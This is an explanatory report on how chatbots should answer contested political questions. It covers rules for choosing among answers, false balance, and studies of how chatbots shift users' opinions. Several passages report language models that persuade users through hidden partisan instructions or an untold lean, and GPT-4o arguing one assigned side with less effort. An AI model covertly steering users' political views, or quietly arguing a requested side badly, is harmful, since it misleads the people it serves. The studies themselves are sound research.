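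A chatbot trained to include marginalised viewpoints may produce a stereotype instead, as GPT-4 did with the person who couldn't see the border. Wang and colleagues connect this to a history of others speaking for disabled people. For example, carers and relatives of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when autistic people themselves preferred accommodations and less stigma. A fluent imitation could make asking the people concerned seem unnecessary.

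More detailed personas might reduce the problem. *The Empty Chair* cites evidence that a model predicts a person's survey answers better, and with less bias, when it has much more information about that person. But *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that richer personas will not prevent the flattening, because they still treat identity as fixed, while real people behave differently in different situations. A small sample of real answers does not guarantee a faithful imitation either. When *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reconstructed survey results from such samples, accuracy declined for some identity groups.

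A chatbot can include a marginalised viewpoint without impersonating anyone. It can report an argument that a migrant workers' organisation has published, name the organisation and mention that other migrant workers disagree. This avoids most of the risk of stereotyping. If the group hasn't published anything, the developer has to ask people directly, which costs far more than writing a prompt.

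## One question answered under each goal: a worked example

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and a developer has five possible answers to choose from. The groups and scores are invented to show how the rules for choosing an answer work, and they don't measure what real people think.

Group A, half of the public, wants a rise. Group B, 40%, opposes one. Group C, the remaining 10%, consists mostly of migrant workers, who want the government to make employers pay the existing rate before anyone argues about a new one. The answers are:

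- Refusal: "I don't discuss political questions."
- A's side: "Yes. Nobody who works full time should be poor, and most employers can afford to pay more."
- Common ground: "Full-time work should cover basic living costs, and small firms need time to adjust to any change."
- Two-sided: "Supporters say a rise would lift low earners out of poverty. Opponents say it would cost some of them their jobs."
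- Three-view: the two-sided answer, followed by "Others say the rate means little while some employers ignore it, and want it enforced first."

Everyone in a group gives an answer the same approval score, from 0 to 1.

| Answer | A (50%) | B (40%) | C (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A's side | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Common ground | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Two-sided | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
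| Three-view | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The three-view answer is longer than the two-sided one, and a third of it covers something A and B didn't ask about, so both like it a little less. It serves two goals by presenting the range of views and including a marginalised one. If C were only 1% of the public, someone who wanted the range of views might leave C's view out, but someone who wanted to give marginalised viewpoints deliberate weight would probably keep it.

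The invented groups disagree more sharply about one-sided answers than the Americans whom Stray and colleagues surveyed.

### Averages, gaps and the lowest score

To find an answer's mean, the developer multiplies each group's score by its share of the public. For the common-ground statement, that gives

0.5 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.37 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.63

The next table gives the mean for every answer, along with the figures that the other rules need.

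| Answer | Mean | Gap between A and B | Lowest score | Highest minus lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.295 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A's side | 0.540 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Common ground | 0.630 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Two-sided | 0.611 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Three-view | 0.563 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The common-ground statement has the highest mean, even though C gives it only 0.20. C is so small that if it gave 0.60 instead, the mean would rise by only 0.04.

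Maximum equal approval, the test of neutrality, gives a different result when A and B are the only sides. The developer first removes every answer that is off the Pareto frontier. This rules out the refusal, despite its gap of zero, because A and B both prefer three of the other answers. It also rules out the three-view answer, because both sides prefer the two-sided one. Of the three remaining answers, the two-sided one has by far the smallest gap, at 0.01.

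The worst-off rule ranks answers only by the lowest score each receives from any group. The three-view answer wins because no group scores it below 0.52, while every other answer gets 0.30 or less from at least one group.

Bakker and colleagues used a welfare formula that ranges from the mean to the worst-off rule, with a higher α giving low scores more weight. The two-sided answer scores highest when α is 1 or 2, but by α = 3 the three-view answer scores higher.

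| Answer | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ground | 0.630 | 0.597 | 0.543 | 0.470 | 0.20 |
| Two-sided | 0.611 | 0.598 | 0.579 | 0.553 | 0.30 |
| Three-view | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.560 | 0.559 | 0.52 |

A developer could therefore get any of the three answers from the same formula by deciding how much a low score should matter. The developer also has to assume that scores are comparable between people. If C's members score more harshly than everyone else, they dislike the common-ground statement less than their 0.20 suggests.

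### Whether C counts as a side

So far, the test of equal approval has left out C. Suppose the developer now counts C as a third side and measures the gap between each answer's highest and lowest scores. The three-view answer returns to the frontier because C prefers it to every other answer. The refusal stays off because all three groups prefer the two-sided answer. The gaps on the frontier are 0.80 for A's side, 0.54 for the common-ground statement, 0.35 for the two-sided answer and 0.13 for the three-view answer. The three-view answer now wins because it has the smallest gap, even though the scores themselves haven't changed.

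Putting C into one of the larger sides would not have this effect. The two-sided answer would still win, despite C's preference for the three-view answer. If the developer decided that C's members really oppose a rise for now and counted them with B, they would make up a fifth of that side and lower its average for the two-sided answer to 0.57, against A's 0.65. If the developer counted C with A, the two-sided answer's gap would be 0.048, just below the common-ground statement's 0.050.

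Equal approval gives C's 10% as much influence as A's 50%. Someone who finds this excessive might prefer another version that Stray and colleagues allow, in which a side's approval should be proportional to its size. The developer can then divide each group's score by its share of the public and choose the answer whose results are closest together. The common-ground statement wins with 1.48, 1.50 and 2.00, compared with 1.30, 1.60 and 3.00 for the two-sided answer and 1.16, 1.30 and 6.50 for the three-view answer. The five answers thus produce three different winners, depending on whether the developer ignores C, counts it equally or counts it in proportion to its size.

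The clustering method that Stray and colleagues suggest for finding sides doesn't settle whether C is included. With three sides, A and B are guaranteed a place because each makes up at least a third of the population, but C is guaranteed one only if the list has at least ten sides. With fewer, the developer could include C or leave it out and still follow the rule.

### What each group can block

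Under the proportional veto core, a group that makes up 40% of the public can block an answer only if all its members prefer more than 60% of the list to that answer. With five equally weighted answers, each makes up 20% of the list.

| Group | Its ranking, best first | Share of the list it must prefer | What it can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | A's side, common ground, two-sided, three-view, refusal | More than 50%, so three answers | Three-view, refusal |
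| B (40%) | Two-sided, common ground, three-view, refusal, A's side | More than 60%, so four answers | A's side |
| C (10%) | Three-view, two-sided, refusal, common ground, A's side | More than 90%, so five answers | Nothing |

A can block the three-view answer because it prefers three of the five answers to it, which is 60% of the list, and it needs more than 50%. B prefers three answers to the refusal, but it needs more than 60%, so it can block only the answer that takes A's side. C can't block anything because it would have to prefer all five answers to the one it wanted to block, and that answer is one of the five.

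Groups can also join forces, but no alliance can block the common-ground statement or the two-sided answer. B and C both prefer the two-sided answer to the common-ground statement, but together they are only half of the public, so they could block the statement only if they both preferred more than half of the list to it. No answer on the list is better than the common-ground statement for both A and B, or for both A and C. The two-sided answer is B's favourite, so only A and C could want to block it, and there is no answer that they both prefer to it.

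The core therefore contains the common-ground statement and the two-sided answer. Chooi and colleagues suggest breaking such ties with the Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. The two-sided answer wins on that count, averaging 2.9 points to the common-ground statement's 2.8. Breaking the tie by mean approval would select the common-ground statement instead.

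The core protects people from a bare majority. Under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, A's side would win if just one voter moved from B to A, because more than half of the public would then prefer it to each of the other answers. But the core doesn't protect C, which could block even its last choice only if a list had at least 11 equally weighted answers.

The core also does not depend on how strongly people feel. An answer's critical ε is zero if the answer is in the core and rises as the answer gets further from it. The three-view answer has a critical ε of 0.3, because A and B together make up 90% of the public and so can block it by both preferring more than 10% of the list to it, and they both prefer two answers, or 40%. A's side also has a critical ε of 0.3, because B and C need more than 50% and prefer 80%. By this measure, the three-view answer, which every group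 scores above 0.5, represents common ground no better than A's side, which half the public scores at 0.20 or below.

### Changing one number

If A's score for the common-ground statement fell from 0.74 to 0.70, the statement's mean would drop to 0.610, and the two-sided answer would have the highest mean, at 0.611. Real scores are rarely precise enough to rely on such a difference. With as few readers per answer as Stray and colleagues had, chance alone could easily shift a group's average by 0.04.

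The result under equal approval between A and B is also fragile. If B's score for the two-sided answer fell from 0.64 to 0.59, the gap between A's and B's scores for that answer would be only 0.06, still less than half the gap for the common-ground statement. But A and B would now both prefer the common-ground statement, so the two-sided answer would drop off the frontier and the common-ground statement would win.

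The worst-off rule is much less sensitive here. The three-view answer would still win unless some group's score for it fell to 0.30 or lower.

The example probably exaggerates how often the rules disagree, because the five answers differ so much. When Bakker and colleagues used different rules to choose among drafts by a single model, the choice of rule made little difference. The only clear difference was the opposite of what one would expect, with groups' lowest ratings higher for statements chosen by the mean than for statements chosen to raise the lowest rating.

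### Changing the list of answers

If nobody had written the three-view answer, the two-sided answer would win under both the worst-off rule and equal approval with three sides. C would count as a full side but still get an answer it scores at 0.30, because counting a group as a side helps it only if somebody has drafted an answer it likes.

Repetition can also change the result. If the model produces two rewordings of the common-ground statement, the list grows to seven answers. A prefers four of them (A's side and all three versions of the common-ground statement) to the two-sided answer. That is 57% of the list, so A can now block the two-sided answer, which leaves only common ground in the core.

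Chooi and colleagues accept that repetition matters, because the weights are supposed to reflect how important each answer is. They suggest, for example, giving more weight to answers that voters value more. Suppose the developer weights each answer by the share of the public that likes it best, so that A's side gets 50%, the two-sided answer 40% and the three-view answer 10%. B and C would prefer only 50% of the list to A's side, which is not quite enough to block it, so the most divisive answer would be in the core.

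Ordinary preference training has a similar weakness. A standard reward model ranks answers by their average win rate, the share of comparisons each one wins against the others. If raters always choose the answer that their group scores higher, and every pair comes up equally often, the win rates are 72.5% for the two-sided answer, 70% for common ground, 50% for A's side, 42.5% for the three-view answer and 15% for the refusal. Without the refusal on the list, the top two answers would tie, because C prefers the refusal to the common-ground statement but prefers the two-sided answer to both.

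Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-copies can significantly change what a standard reward model learns. If the developer adds a second refusal to this list, and raters choose between the two refusals at random, the three-view answer's win rate rises to 54% and overtakes that of A's side, which stays at 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind about either answer. They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, so that two refusals count for about as much as one, which would restore the original order in this example. They also tried the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters, and near-copies affected it much less than the standard method.

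A developer can also look for a better answer. Suppose an editor shortens the two-sided answer, adds a few words about employers who ignore the legal rate, and gets scores of 0.66 from A, 0.65 from B and 0.60 from C. The new answer would have the highest mean, at 0.65, and would also win under the worst-off rule and under equal approval, with either two or three sides. No group could block it. The rules picked different answers mostly because the original list made the developer choose between pleasing A and B and including C. That choice may be unavoidable on some questions, but a developer can't know that after testing only five answers.

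## Which questions count as contested, and the problem of false balance

All five answers in the worked example were based on the assumption that the minimum wage is an open question. The same arithmetic could be applied to whether the Holocaust happened. If group C were made up of deniers, the worst-off rule might well pick an answer that included their view. A developer therefore has to decide whether a question is open before pursuing any of the four goals.

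Teachers also have to choose between presenting one answer as correct and setting out several for students to judge. *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) points out that teachers are professionally accountable for this choice. Philosophers of education have debated three tests for making it.

### Three tests for an open question

The behavioural test counts a question as open if many people disagree about it. Anyone can apply it with a survey, but it counts almost any question as open. The teachers' magazine Tes discusses a school principal, Latson, who treated the Holocaust as controversial because not everyone believes it happened. Tes calls this absurd, given the weight of evidence.

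The British philosopher R. F. Dearden proposed an epistemic test, which depends on what people have reason to believe. He defined a matter as controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without either view being "contrary to reason". Widespread denial therefore doesn't make a question controversial if the evidence has settled it, but a view with few supporters can if the arguments for it are good. Michael Hand gave the best-known defence of this test in 2008. He surveys later objections in *Revisited* (2025) and still defends the test.

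Under the political test, a question is open unless a society's public values settle it. A liberal democracy is committed to equal citizenship, so its schools can teach equal citizenship as settled, but it has no official view on whether God exists. The test appeals to people who think the state shouldn't take sides between its citizens' religious and moral outlooks. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) argues against confining schools to what politically reasonable citizens accept. He thinks the restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its defenders try to avoid them.

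The table shows how each test treats three questions.

| Question | Behavioural test | Epistemic test | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is human activity warming the climate? | Open | Settled | Open, because values can't settle a factual question |
| Should the government tax carbon? | Open | Open | Open |
| Should a minority have equal legal rights? | Open wherever enough people object | Settled, if moral arguments can settle anything | Settled in a liberal democracy |

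On the climate, only the epistemic test gives a sensible result. Supporters of the political test can avoid this problem by applying it only to moral and political questions and leaving the rest to science. All three tests give the same result on the carbon tax.

Equal rights are the hardest case. In 2007 Hand applied the epistemic test to whether homosexual acts are wrong, and concluded that schools should teach that they are not wrong. But a developer who thinks reason can never settle a moral question would have to treat both equal rights and slavery as open questions. The political test avoids this problem in a liberal democracy, but in a country whose public values put one religion above the others, it would settle the question of equal rights against religious minorities.

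Language models may be applying something closer to the behavioural test. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) told several models to answer yes or no to questions on a range of topics. They failed to do so in at most 11% of answers in any condition, but showed a clear tendency to avoid direct answers on LGBT rights and abortion. Many people who regard abortion as an open question think equal rights for gay people are settled. A model that hedges on both is probably reacting to how heated the topics are.

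A developer can use different tests for different questions. In *Teaching Controversial Issues*, the philosopher of education Emil Sætra (2019) takes a pragmatic view, arguing that the debate over the right test rests on false assumptions. It seems reasonable to use the epistemic test for factual questions, and to treat a moral question as settled when it counts as settled under both the epistemic and political tests. Equal legal rights would then be settled in most democracies, and the carbon tax would stay open.

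### False balance and the opposite error

A chatbot that gives climate scientists and climate deniers a paragraph each creates false balance, because it presents two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. In a Northwestern University article (2022), the psychologist David Rapp illustrates the problem with medical advice. If 99 doctors recommended surgery to save your life and one disagreed, you would probably listen to the 99. News reports, however, often set one scientist against one denier, as if opinion were evenly split.

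The opposite error is to treat an open question as settled. A chatbot would make this error if it said economists have shown that the government should tax carbon, because economics can't establish who ought to bear the cost. The same error can occur with factual questions. In early 2020 many health authorities advised the public against wearing masks, and a chatbot that had treated their advice as settled would have had to reverse its answer within months. In one respect this error is worse than false balance, which still includes the better-supported answer.

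Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether sycophancy pushes three small open models towards false balance when users sound doubtful about climate change, vaccines or evolution, and found no such shift. When users expressed strong doubts about climate science, Meta's Llama model used more language asserting the scientific consensus, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. Over five turns of growing pressure about the climate, it also became less firm on basic facts, though firmer in correcting myths. Cheon mostly measured these changes by counting assertive and hedging phrases, which is a rough guide to what a reader would take away.

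### What two-sided answers do to beliefs about settled matters

Experiments with chatbots seem at first to favour showing both sides even when one is wrong. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and participants could question them. In others, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was false about half the time.

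Participants were right more often after the debates. After hearing a single adviser, they were slightly less accurate overall, but that average combines the results for honest and false advice. Separating the two, using the figures Rahman and colleagues report, gives a different result.

| What participants heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Two advisers, one on each side | 63% | 70% |
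| One adviser, arguing for the true answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the false answer | 61% | 37% |

A debate is a useful protection when nobody knows whether the adviser is right, but a plain case for the true answer works much better when the developer knows it. Deciding whether a question is settled therefore affects what users believe.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit on unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. A single adviser, again assigned to either side, produced no improvement. Still, more than four in ten of those who read the debate chose the false answer, even though the question had a known correct answer.

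Debaters in these experiments also saw and answered each other's arguments. A chatbot that puts two paragraphs side by side leaves a false claim in the second unanswered, so it may do worse than a debate. The closest test of that format used a scripted chatbot that offered equal numbers of mainstream and alternative climate articles, but it measured users' trust rather than their beliefs.

Experiments with written text come closer to the format of a chatbot's answer, though not to the medium. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed 393 Americans how a panel of economists had voted on an economic statement. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a comment from one economist on each side and knew that Koehler had selected the comments this way. Even so, on issues where nearly all the economists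 agreed, those who read the comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy.

Other researchers have found that clearly stating where the evidence lies can counter the effects of false balance. In three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp, contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement even when the mainstream view appeared alongside them. Readers who then saw a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs became more accurate. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* likewise found that a message about the scientific consensus offset the effect of falsely balanced coverage. It also found that such coverage affected perceived consensus more than people's other attitudes to climate change.

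These results are compatible with Koehler's, even though the comments misled his participants when they had exact figures. He compared participants who saw comments and figures with participants who saw only figures, while the other experiments compared contrarian views with and without a corrective statement. A corrective statement can help a great deal and still leave readers worse off than if they had never seen the fringe view. A chatbot should therefore explain a fringe view and say how little evidence supports it if a user asks, but it usually has no reason to bring one up otherwise.

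Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, state the general principle that journalists should give each position as much weight as the evidence for it warrants. This works well for the question of what causes global warming, but it doesn't determine how much space to give the two sides of a dispute about values.

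### Separating the facts from the values

The economists in Koehler's study belonged to a University of Chicago panel. Their votes are more than ten years old but show how much the factual part of a political question can vary.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions at less cost than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
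| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

A chatbot that gave both sides equal room on each statement would be roughly right about the minimum wage and badly misleading about the carbon tax. But the 93% agreed only on a comparison of costs, which doesn't settle whether to have the tax. A good answer can keep the two apart:

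"Human activity is warming the climate, mainly through burning fossil fuels. Most economists think a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules do. The cost to your household would depend on the tax rate and on how the government uses the money. Whether the tax is worth the cost is a matter of values. Supporters stress what we owe to later generations, while opponents object to making heating and driving more expensive for people who have little choice about either."

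The first two sentences state what the evidence supports, the third states what the answer depends on, and only the last part sets out two sides. Some people oppose the tax because they reject the claim in the first sentence. If a user asks about them, the chatbot should say so, but it can report their belief without treating it as equally well supported.

The separation is sometimes harder to make. The same panel considered whether letting taxis charge more at busy times raises "consumer welfare", and 86% agreed. One of the few economists who disagreed wrote "Efficiency is NOT the same as welfare!" and added that the policy was probably good but that some people would lose by it. This objection was partly about values, which entered a poll about effects through the word "welfare". A chatbot that reported only the 86% would leave it out.

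Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes about facts are about which sources to believe and how to interpret them. If so, users who distrust climate scientists won't accept a factual claim about the climate just because a chatbot states it separately from the values. The chatbot can at least describe the evidence for the claim, so that these users know what they would have to reject.

### Does approval from both sides encourage accuracy?

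Stray and colleagues hope that maximum equal approval will itself push chatbots towards the truth. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so an answer that includes one should lose approval among the people it argues against. They cite research in which political motives helped people check facts together. The rule should favour accurate answers when a false claim helps one side and the other side recognises that it is false.

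It should do the reverse when both sides share the mistake. Suppose supporters and opponents of foreign aid both believe it takes up a quarter of their country's budget, when it really takes up 1%. The invented scores below compare that case with an exaggeration about a carbon tax.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, accurate | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Carbon tax, exaggerating the cost to households | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
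| Foreign aid, accurate (1%) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Foreign aid, repeating the false figure (25%) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Supporters of the carbon tax mark down the exaggeration, so the rule picks the accurate answer because its gap is smaller. On foreign aid, nobody objects to the false figure, and both sides mark down the true one because they think the chatbot got it wrong. The accurate answer is then off the Pareto frontier, so the rule excludes it before comparing the gaps. Supporters of aid could use the true figure to argue that so small a sum is affordable, but they don't know that it's true. Citing the official budget might win back some approval, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it would be enough.

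A third possibility is that one side holds the false belief and the other tolerates it. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, built the scripted climate chatbot mentioned above, which offered four mainstream headlines and four alternative ones, two of which referred to secret plots. The first of their two studies included 177 Americans, 84 of them strong believers in conspiracy theories. Both groups responded positively to the chatbot, and the believers trusted it more. The believers also spent more time reading the alternative summaries than the mainstream ones, according to Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*.

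Both groups, then, approved of the chatbot despite its false balance. Dubey and colleagues didn't test an accurate chatbot, so the study doesn't show that one would have done worse. Dubey warned that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimise misinformation.

Stray and colleagues also suggest that factual arguments may persuade better than weak ones, so people who read balanced answers would form truer beliefs. Two articles on political persuasion by chatbots, summarised by Science Media Centre Spain, support part of this. Chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them dense factual information, but asking a chatbot to be more persuasive risked more inaccurate information.

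The obvious remedy is to remove answers that contain false claims first, and then look for maximum equal approval among the rest. The 1% answer would then win on foreign aid. PARETO partly avoids the problem by including questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. A chatbot can't do the same, because its users ask both kinds of question.

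### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic's constitution comes close to adopting the epistemic test. It limits Claude's reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. It also says Claude should state plainly what the evidence clearly shows, even when some users won't like it.

OpenAI's general statements are less specific. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists factual accuracy among OpenAI's basic standards and says that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion". That principle allows a conversation about a flat Earth but doesn't specify how the model should answer. The 2025 Model Spec generally told the model not to take a stance on moral questions, but it made an exception for grave violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide.

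Google's researchers chose by hand which topics to include when they trained PaLM 2 to be neutral. Outsiders can easily inspect a list like this, but every topic needs a separate decision. A general rule leaves those decisions to the model, and models have in the past treated basic human rights as a matter of opinion.

### Opinion polls, experts and the law

A developer could avoid these judgements by relying on an outside standard. Opinion polls are the simplest, and Stray and colleagues' rule for choosing sides also depends on how many people hold a position. The researchers argue that suppressing even a dangerous idea is usually unwise once many people believe it, because a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They allow exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence. Their argument is a good reason for a chatbot to discuss a popular falsehood and treat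 its believers with respect, but it doesn't justify presenting the falsehood as well supported.

Using polls to decide which claims to include also rewards anyone who can spread a claim widely enough. The Australian National University's *‘Fuel to the fire’* describes a study in which over 90% of participants endorsed climate science, yet climate sceptics' claims still seemed truer to them after repetition. If enough repetition took a claim past the threshold for inclusion, the chatbot would repeat it too.

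Experts are a better guide to facts, but they have no special authority over values, and a majority of them can be wrong or uninformed. If only 10% of raters recognise a coded insult, for example, they know something that the other 90% don't. A developer who relies on experts should therefore consider how strong the evidence is as well as how many experts agree, and reopen a question when the evidence changes.

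The law has the advantage that everyone can read it and voters can change it. In the United Kingdom, government guidance has told schools how to handle political topics. The New Zealand Initiative's *Teaching children to participate in the contest of ideas* quotes Nadhim Zahawi, then education secretary, as saying that "contested theories and opinions must not be presented to young people as facts". A teaching union leader objected that the guidance would make teachers reluctant to cover controversial topics at all. A rule like Zahawi's leaves open which theories are contested, and anyone who fears punishment for guessing wrong has a reason to stay silent. A company under similar pressure could train its chatbot to refuse questions on such topics.

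The law is least useful as a guide to whether a minority should have equal rights, because the law is often what the dispute is about. If a chatbot treated each country's law as the settled answer, it would tell people that they deserve equal rights only where they already have them.

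## What each kind of answer does to users' beliefs

Once a developer has decided that a question is open, the choice between the goals depends partly on how the answers affect users. Supporters of common ground expect it to reduce division. Supporters of neutrality expect users to form their own opinions without a push from the chatbot. Presenting a range of views should help users understand the dispute, and giving extra weight to marginalised viewpoints should teach them something they would otherwise have missed.

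Few experiments test these predictions directly. Most study what happens when a chatbot leans to one side, which is the problem neutrality is meant to solve.

### Talking to a model with a hidden slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). Each person talked to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a third group used a neutral version. None of the participants knew that the model might be biased.

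In one task, participants learned about obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. On subjects that conservatives usually support, the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative model as for Democrats who used the neutral one. On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative model made those odds about four times as high for both Democrats and Republicans.

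In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and revised it. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for participants whose model was biased against their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
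| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The clearest differences from the neutral group were in education and veterans' services for Democrats, and in education and public safety for Republicans. The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as protecting citizens (the conservative model) or a fairer society (the liberal model). Either point could appear in an accurate answer, so checking a chatbot's facts would not reveal the slant.

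The neutral model also changed people's opinions, even though it had refused to take a position on 76% of the items in a political quiz. After using it, supporters of both parties became more liberal on the liberal-supported subjects. The openly liberal model didn't shift opinions on those subjects any further than the neutral one did. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people hold loose opinions about policies they have barely heard of and on which party leaders have given them no cue. A plain description may then be enough to persuade them. This is a failure of neutrality of effect, but it doesn't show that the model treated the two sides differently.

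### When nobody asked the model to persuade

That experiment instructed its models to be partisan. A more realistic case is a chatbot with only the lean it picked up in training. The best-known early test of one is *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), in which 695 registered voters exchanged five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. They discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the expected candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. The instructions did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three spoke more favourably of Biden, even to Trump supporters.

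Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among people who had been neutral, and stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters. Compared with 240 other voters who wrote down their thoughts without using a chatbot, the three models raised support for Biden by between 1.5 and 2.3 points.

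Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This measure counts anyone above 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote, which makes the change look more dramatic. The models and the election contest in the study are both long out of date.

Newer experiments have had mixed results on whether a model's ordinary political lean changes users' views. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model whose political position they had already measured. On average, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The shift came entirely from models instructed to argue one side, which moved voters over 10 points more than models without such instructions.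 Models without these instructions had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out any effect as large as the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, did find an effect. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most participants then spoke aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers either told the model which of the two positions to maintain or didn't assign it one. They never told it to persuade.

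| Position given to the model | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |

The shift without an assigned position is small, but it is in the direction that GPT-4o's known lean would predict. One retired model and one topic are not enough to overturn the null result from Aldahoul and colleagues. Their study also counted movement towards the position that a particular model had expressed, whereas the other two studies counted movement in one fixed direction. The safest reading is that deliberate slant reliably changes opinions, while an ordinary lean changes them slightly on some topics and not measurably on others.

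Even a slight effect on users' beliefs would come partly from fine-tuning. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three openly available models before and after fine-tuning. The models' answers to survey questions mostly put them near the centre of American opinion before it, and close to strong Democrats afterwards in all three cases.

Explaining the shifts is harder than detecting them. Potter and colleagues could not tell which features of the conversations had swayed voters. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that this problem is general. Researchers can assign people to a chatbot at random, but each person replies differently, so the conversations soon diverge. The experiment then measures the effect of being assigned to that chatbot, not necessarily the effect of any particular thing it said.

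The experiments on budgets, Biden and feminism also don't show how long the changes last, because they all measured opinions straight after the conversation. Potter and colleagues note that the effects of political campaigning usually fade, but they also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 weakened belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months. In that experiment, the model was trying to persuade people, and the evidence supported its case.

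### Two essays of unequal effort

A developer might accept some lean in default answers as long as the chatbot argues equally well for whichever side a user requests, but GPT-4o did not. When it had to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, it offered new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed the stated reasons of 83% of the users who disagreed with it. When it had to argue the opposite, it offered new evidence in 88% of conversations but addressed the stated reasons of only 24% of those who disagreed. More often, it hedged or changed the subject.

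The participants rated the model about equally persuasive in both roles, although it changed their views two and a half times as much in one as in the other. A user who asks for the case against her own view may therefore get a poor one and not realise it. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for the "too far" position may be scarcer, which would produce the same pattern even in a fair model. Either way, a test of equal treatment that compares only opening answers would miss the difference, because much of it lay in how the model responded to objections.

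### Warning the user

Disclosing a model's slant may not be enough to protect users, because people who notice a slant do not seem to discount it. About 54% of the people who used a slanted model in the budget and opinion tasks recognised that it was biased, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else. Fisher and colleagues caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed slightly less affected, but only in some comparisons. Aldahoul and colleagues found that familiarity with language models made no difference.

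Experiments that vary the warning itself are more encouraging. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning helped protect participants who saw it before talking with a model that was trying to change their minds. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), with about 2,100 participants, found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased. These results are consistent with the earlier one, because someone who notices a model's slant halfway through a conversation has already heard its arguments, whereas a warning comes first.

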